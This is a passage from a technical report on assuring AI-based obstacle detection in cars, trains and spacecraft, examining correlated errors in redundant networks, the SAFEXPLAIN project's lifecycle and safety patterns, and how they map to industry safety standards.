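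The 10% is an assumption, and the available experiments suggest it is optimistic. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detection networks on images from a driving simulator and tested all 21 pairs. For each pair, they report how often both networks were wrong and how often at least one was. From these two rates we can calculate the networks' average error rate and the highest joint error rate possible if their errors were independent.

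| Pair | Average error rate | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 20.3% | at most 4.1% | 15.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 18.5% | at most 3.4% | 9.6% |
| FCOS and SSD (different designs) | 19.6% | at most 3.9% | 7.1% |

FCOS and SSD had the fewest joint errors of any pair, yet typically more than a third of either network's errors coincided with an error by the other. For the two YOLO networks, the share was about three quarters. These percentages do not apply to a carefully developed obstacle detector, because they come from general-purpose detectors in one simulated town and count false detections as well as misses. Carefully developed networks would probably still share errors, because a small, distant or half-hidden object is hard for any network that works from the same image.

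Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tried harder to make networks independent, using separate training data, different architectures and different starting values, but the errors still had a correlation of about 0.60. In the two-channel example, that correlation would give a joint miss rate of about 0.6%, so the second channel would catch only four in ten of the first channel's misses. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not to the level of independent channels. The tasks were simple, such as recognising handwritten characters, so the results are of limited use to a vehicle manufacturer.

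Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* that redundancy and diversity can help reconcile deep learning with functional safety. Abella and colleagues say that diverse redundancy makes it less likely that one fault or misprediction leads to a failure, but SAFEXPLAIN's researchers do not claim that the redundant channels are independent. The patterns also add supervisors and a fallback to these channels, so an unfamiliar image can trigger a safe response even when both channels agree.

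This reply is convincing for hardware faults and for borderline predictions. It is weaker for gaps in the training data, especially if both channels run the same network on altered copies of one image, because a network that never learned to recognise a crouching person won't learn it from added noise. Nagao and Machida's camera experiment supports this, although they moved the camera instead of adding noise. With one network and one camera, the system handled 80.6% of objects correctly. Adding a second camera 30 centimetres to the side raised the share that at least one channel got right to 84.5%, while adding a different network raised it to 90.4%. With one network, it took five cameras to reach about the same figure. A team that needs protection against gaps in the data should therefore prefer different networks trained on different data, ideally with a different type of sensor as well.

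Even then, the voter has to select the right answer. With five different networks, at least one was right for 95.6% of objects, but the system cannot identify which one. Nagao and Machida also measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false detections. As they added networks one by one, voting scored highest with four, at 0.609, barely above the best single network's 0.588.

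Common causes also affect how much testing the team has to do. To show with 95% confidence that a pair of channels misses fewer than 0.01% of people, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss. If they could assume that the channels fail independently, they would only have to show that each channel misses fewer than 1%. By Gottschalk and colleagues' method, this takes about 370 encounters per channel, or 740 in all. But the experiments contradict that assumption, so an assessor should ask for tests in which both channels face the same people, and should base the joint miss rate on those tests.

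### Errors per image and failures per hour

Standards set some targets in failures per hour, which are easy to compare wrongly with a network's error rate. Slides from NVIDIA in 2021 give the ISO 26262 targets for random hardware failures as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. One FIT is one failure in a billion hours, so 10 FIT is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

Converting a miss rate per image into a rate per hour requires facts about the road as well as the network. Suppose the detector misses a visible person in 0.11% of images, a person appears in the vehicle's path once every 100 hours, and the vehicle has 20 images in which to detect them. If each image were an independent chance to detect the person, the probability of missing them in all 20 would be about 10⁻⁵⁹. If, with the same miss rate per image, a person missed in one image were missed in all of them, the vehicle would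 fail to brake about once in 91,000 hours, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The truth is somewhere in between, and only tests on complete encounters can show where. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images taken less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres, but they present this as ad hoc.

An hourly rate for missed people, even if correct, should not be compared with the 10 FIT target, which covers only random hardware faults. A miss on working hardware falls under SOTIF. The team therefore needs two arguments for a redundant detector, and evidence for one does not support the other. It can inject hardware faults and count how many the comparison between channels catches, and it can test the detector on people and count how many both channels miss.

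### The fallback and the Simplex architecture

The idea of backing up a complex component with a simple one is older than deep learning. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system while a monitor checks its physical state. If the system approaches a state from which a simple, verified controller could not recover, the monitor switches control to that controller. As in CLEARSY's design for finding clear track, safety does not depend on the complex component.

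SAFEXPLAIN's fallbacks work in a similar way, but the supervisor's task is harder than a Simplex monitor's. A Simplex monitor can measure speed and distance to a known obstacle, but the supervisor has no way to measure whether the network has overlooked somebody. If it detects nothing unusual about the image, nothing triggers the fallback.

For the detector with a 40-metre radar, a true Simplex guarantee would require the monitor to limit the vehicle to about 63 km/h at all times, because the radar cannot prevent a collision if the vehicle is travelling faster than that when a person comes into the radar's range. The network's longer range would then bring no gain in speed. If the manufacturer wants to drive at 105 km/h, only the network can detect people early enough. Above 63 km/h the network is therefore implementing the safety function, even if the design documents describe it differently,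 and the team needs the redundant pattern and the evidence that goes with it.

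## Showing compliance for cars, trains and spacecraft

An assessor eventually checks the evidence for an obstacle detector against the standards of one industry. On Zenodo, SAFEXPLAIN describes AI-FSM as an extension of functional safety management in general and names no individual standard. The CORDIS summary of the safety patterns mentions "standards and ongoing initiatives" without listing them. A product team therefore has to map AI-FSM and the patterns to its industry's standards itself, or at least check an existing mapping.

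The table is a starting point. "Project" marks a link that SAFEXPLAIN made itself, and "comparison" marks a match based only on what the standard and the output each cover.

| Standard | Subject | Closest SAFEXPLAIN output | Link | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics | Diagnostics, redundant channels | Comparison | Fault rates for the actual hardware |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Hazards without a fault | Scenario catalogue, supervisors | Project | Conditions nobody has listed |
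| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | AI-FSM | Comparison | A check against the final text |
| EN 50126, EN 50129 | Railway safety process and safety case | AI-FSM records, safety patterns | Comparison | Agreed criteria for trained networks |
| EN 50716 (replaces EN 50128) | Railway software | AI-FSM with conventional FSM | Comparison | Verification of learned behaviour |
| ECSS-Q-ST-40 | Safety of space systems | Safety Pattern 2 | Comparison | Evidence that channels fail separately |
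| ECSS-E-ST-40, ECSS-Q-ST-80 | Space software and its assurance | AI-FSM | Comparison | Agreement with the customer on AI evidence |

### Cars

For a car's obstacle detector, ISO 26262 covers faults, SOTIF covers functional insufficiencies and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, explains that a component without AI stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system.

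In the obstacle detector, the code that resizes each camera image would therefore go through the conventional process, and the network through the AI process. Among the safeguards, a voter that compares boxes is conventional software, but an autoencoder that detects unfamiliar images is a trained network and falls under ISO/PAS 8800. Adding supervisors can thus increase the amount of AI the team has to justify.

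AI-FSM keeps the existing ISO 26262 process, and the patterns' diagnostics and redundant channels address hardware faults. The manufacturer still has to provide figures showing how often its own processor fails and what share of those failures the checks catch.

SOTIF requires a team to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to search for unknown ones. exida Development wrote its catalogue for the first task. It describes how the intended function should work in specific situations, with separate scenarios for cars, trains and aerospace. For example, a team could take a scenario in which a car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing, add a triggering condition such as low sun behind the pedestrian, specify when braking must begin, and run the case in a simulator or on a test track.

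A catalogue of triggering conditions may be incomplete, but recorded drives can help estimate how often unlisted ones will come up. Suppose 20 triggering conditions each occurred exactly once in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. By a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next encounter brings an unlisted condition is then about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. Many such conditions will be harmless, but 0.2% is twice the team's limit for the miss rate in the earlier example, so it would be too early to stop looking.

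ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, eight months after the first public release of AI-FSM, so that release cannot have followed the final text. CORDIS reports that the project was in contact with standardization bodies and could see where their work was heading, so that its solutions would match the standards once final. AI-FSM and ISO/PAS 8800 are therefore likely to be broadly similar, and both cover data, training and operation. A team that wants to claim compliance still has to compare AI-FSM with the published document clause by clause.

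According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for verification tests of the AI system as a whole and of its components, including the steps before and after the model. Tests of the network alone would not reveal some failures. For example, a network can detect a distant person correctly, but a later filter that removes very small boxes can discard the result.

NavInfo's automotive case study began with broad aims. As AIODP's *Enabling self-driving cars to use advanced-AI functionalities safely* (2023) describes them, the car would detect road users, estimate their distance, predict their paths and avoid collisions. The version released in September 2025 runs in CARLA, a driving simulator. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) lists its main parts:

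- A perception node detects lanes and objects.
- A decision node combines the results by fixed rules, issues collision warnings and decides when to brake.
- A supervision node watches for anomalies and for a drop in the quality of perception.
- A controller operates the simulated car, and the project's middleware starts the other parts and monitors their health.

The description does not mention path prediction. The braking decision is made by rules that an assessor can read, which is an advantage, but the rules can act only on objects that the perception node reports.

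A simulator stores the position of every pedestrian, so counting missed pedestrians is much easier there than on a road, but the published description gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate or braking delay. The demonstration is evidence that the parts of the architecture run together on the middleware. NavInfo has published the code, so another team could measure the miss rate in CARLA, though it would still need real recordings to support a claim about real streets.

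### Trains

Railway engineers work mainly with three CENELEC standards. EN 50126 sets out how to manage reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over a system's life, EN 50128 governs software, and EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic signalling systems and their safety cases. In 2023 CENELEC replaced both EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on board trains with EN 50716. New projects should use EN 50716, although much research on AI in railways still cites EN 50128.

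These standards developed around trains with drivers. safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless regional trains, lists obstacle detection among the driver's tasks at the lower grades of automation. At grade 4 there are no staff on the train, so a machine has to detect obstacles instead. Driverless metros have run at this grade for decades, but on closed lines, often with platform doors.

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) ask whether a driverless freight train on open track could be certified. They identify three issues that the railway standards do not cover. First, safety depends on complete and unbiased training data as well as correct software. Second, a system that learns or changes its plans may behave differently after certification. Third, the machine takes over the driver's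 responsibility for rules, including legal and ethical ones.

AI-FSM addresses the first of these through data management, and a team can deal with the second by freezing the network and repeating the lifecycle whenever they retrain it. Neither AI-FSM nor the patterns resolve the third. Even with a perfect detector, for example, someone would still have to decide how a train should respond to a person standing a metre from the track.

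Peleska and colleagues restrict AI to perception. Conventional software receives the detections and slows or stops the train by fixed rules, so engineers can certify most of the system under the CENELEC standards. For perception, they use SOTIF and ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous systems whose examples come mainly from cars. They conclude that freight and metro trains of this design are certifiable but high-speed passenger trains are not, because nobody had published reliable failure figures for camera-based obstacle detection above 120 km/h. They call the exercise a thought experiment, and no prototype for open track had full certification at grade 4 when they wrote.

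The train design has three subsystems with two channels each, and the voter accepts a result only if all three subsystems agree. Otherwise the train goes to a safe state. With cameras alone, at up to 120 km/h, the calculated hazard rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is acceptable for SIL 3.

The calculation treats the redundant channels as independent, which the experiments with redundant networks described earlier give good reason to doubt. With a 1% miss rate per subsystem, all three would miss one obstacle in a million if their misses were independent, but about one in a thousand with the shared causes assumed in the earlier example. An assessor should therefore ask for a model that includes shared misses, at a rate measured on real scenes. The strict voting rule also increases false alarms. If each subsystem raises one in 1% of empty scenes, the train will react needlessly in about 3%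 of them.

The testing method in the same work may be more useful to a team that follows AI-FSM. Running all of a network's code shows little about how well the network has been tested, so Peleska and colleagues divide the possible input images into classes according to how the network's layers process them. They use these classes to plan statistical tests and calculate the remaining error probability with an upper confidence limit. AI-FSM's verification work could include such a method, which would give the assessor a measure of coverage that relates to what the network has learned.

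*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), also from safe.trAIn, points out that railways still have no agreed standard for assessing machine learning, so it is unclear what a safety argument has to satisfy. The process it describes includes independent reviews and assessments of the driverless train's safety case. It would help a manufacturer to agree the form of the AI evidence with its assessor before collecting any data.

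SAFEXPLAIN's railway case was meant to test a safety pattern for fully autonomous trains. According to AIODP's description, the network would locate people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors. By July 2025, insideHPC was describing the railway version of the Core Demo as a tool for finding anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics. These functions have different hazards, since the first could miss a person and the second a failing component. Neither account gives detection rates, so there is no figure to compare with the hazard rate that Peleska and colleagues calculated.

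### Spacecraft

In space projects, safety covers damage as well as injury. *Standardization Training*, a European Space Agency course (Nardi, 2023), defines safety as keeping the risk of injury and of damage acceptably low. A collision between two uncrewed satellites is therefore a safety matter even if it hurts nobody.

ECSS's *Space product assurance Safety* (2017) specifies what a project must accomplish but not how to organise the work, which leaves a team room to use AI-FSM. Its central rule, on failure tolerance, is that no single failure or operator error may have critical or catastrophic consequences, and no combination of two independent failures or operator errors may have catastrophic consequences. Separate ECSS standards cover software engineering and software product assurance. ECSS also issued a machine learning handbook in November 2024, but its handbooks give only non-binding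 guidance.

The failure tolerance rule fits SAFEXPLAIN's patterns fairly well, provided the team counts a wrong output from a working network as a failure. A second channel or a supervisor then has to catch every such error that could cause a collision. If both channels were trained on the same images, one gap in the data can cause errors in both, and the team cannot present those errors as two independent failures.

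In AIKO's case study, a spacecraft approaches another satellite without human control. *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Embedded Systems* (AIKO, 2025) describes a network that estimates the target's pose, meaning its position and orientation, from greyscale camera images. The navigation and control system needs this estimate to steer. AIKO ran the software on an NVIDIA Orin AGX and built it to Safety Pattern 2, which combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision.

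A train can brake to a stop on its rails, but a spacecraft needs a good estimate of the target's position even to hold still beside it. It is usually safer for the spacecraft to abort and withdraw along a path planned in advance. However, the spacecraft has more time to react. Closing at 5 centimetres a second, it moves only one centimetre while waiting for two more images, compared with 3.3 metres for the car in the earlier example. AIKO could therefore use a supervisor that waits for several suspicious images before it reacts, which would reduce false alarms.

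AIKO showed the system at an event in Barcelona, which AIODP's *TRUSTWORTHY AI IN SAFETY-CRITICAL SYSTEMS* (2025) dates to 23 September 2025. During a simulated approach, the team added sensor noise, delayed some frames and deliberately disturbed the model. AIKO reports that the diagnostics detected each injected anomaly while a safety control module kept checking whether docking was feasible. These anomalies were a sensible choice because they covered the input, the timing and the network itself.

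AIKO's account omits the number of trials, the false alarm rate and the accuracy of the pose estimates. If the team injected ten anomalies and the diagnostics caught them all, this would show with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 74%. To support a rate of 99%, the team would need about 300 injections without a miss. The false alarm rate matters just as much, because diagnostics that raised an alarm on every frame would also have caught every anomaly.

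The team also knew in advance what it was injecting. A harder test would use clean images that arrive on time but lead the network to a wrong pose, perhaps because the target looks nearly the same from two sides. The camera and timing would both be normal, so only a second estimate of the pose could reveal the error.

A live demonstration on the ground is too little support for AIKO's conclusion that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality". A flight project would still have to show, among other things, that its processor can withstand radiation. In October 2026, *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Vidal Franco and Neophytides, 2026) still discussed the barriers to operational use of AI in fields that include guidance and control.

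### Outside assessment and later use

According to CORDIS, "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the lifecycle positively by March 2024. CORDIS does not name these entities or give their criteria, and it mentions the assessment only for the lifecycle, not for the safety patterns or the case studies. An assessor who receives a safety plan based on AI-FSM should ask for the assessment report, because its value depends on who did the assessment, which version they read and any conditions they attached.

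The Barcelona Supercomputing Center describes an assessment of SAFEXPLAIN's solutions in an industrial toolset from exida. The company also acts as an independent certification body, according to its own slides (O'Brien, 2025). But exida Development was a SAFEXPLAIN partner, so its judgement cannot replace an outside opinion.

Even a favourable outside review of AI-FSM would only address whether a team that follows the method is likely to produce suitable evidence. Two teams could follow it equally well and build detectors that miss 0.05% and 5% of people at night. The review would apply to both, so a product certifier would have to judge each detector separately, with its own network, processor and ODD.

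In the car industry, a company can also have its processes certified. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, for the management processes of a development centre at Dongfeng, a Chinese carmaker. TÜV Rheinland offers product certification separately, so each of Dongfeng's AI functions still needs a safety case. The announcement also shows that a certifier can now audit against the published text, which was impossible when SAFEXPLAIN released AI-FSM.

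SAFEXPLAIN's results remained in use after the funding ended. In October 2025 the project released an updated package of its middleware and Core Demo. According to SAFEXPLAIN (2025), the package includes a ready-to-run container, so outsiders can try the architecture without building it. Two months later, a workshop in Salerno included *Alignment and complementarity between AI-FSM and ASPICE MLE* (2025), which examined the railway demonstration. ASPICE is a model that the car industry uses to assess how well suppliers develop software, and version 4.0 includes processes for machine learning.

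The comparison found strong compatibility between the two lifecycles, with some warnings and limitations. It also found that matching processes at a high level was not enough, and that individual practices and the documents they produce need a more detailed mapping. Given the compatibility, a supplier that already works under ASPICE can probably add AI-FSM without running two unrelated processes. But ASPICE measures the quality of a development process, so the result does not show whether the railway system detects what it should.

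The general standards are also changing. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in February 2025 to adopt ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, which will set requirements for AI in functional safety. It covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, and AI tools that help engineers design or verify safety functions. The first two closely match SAFEXPLAIN's distinction between a network that implements the safety function and one surrounded by conventional safeguards. AI-FSM offers less guidance on the third, such as using a language model to write braking software, because it addresses AI inside the product.
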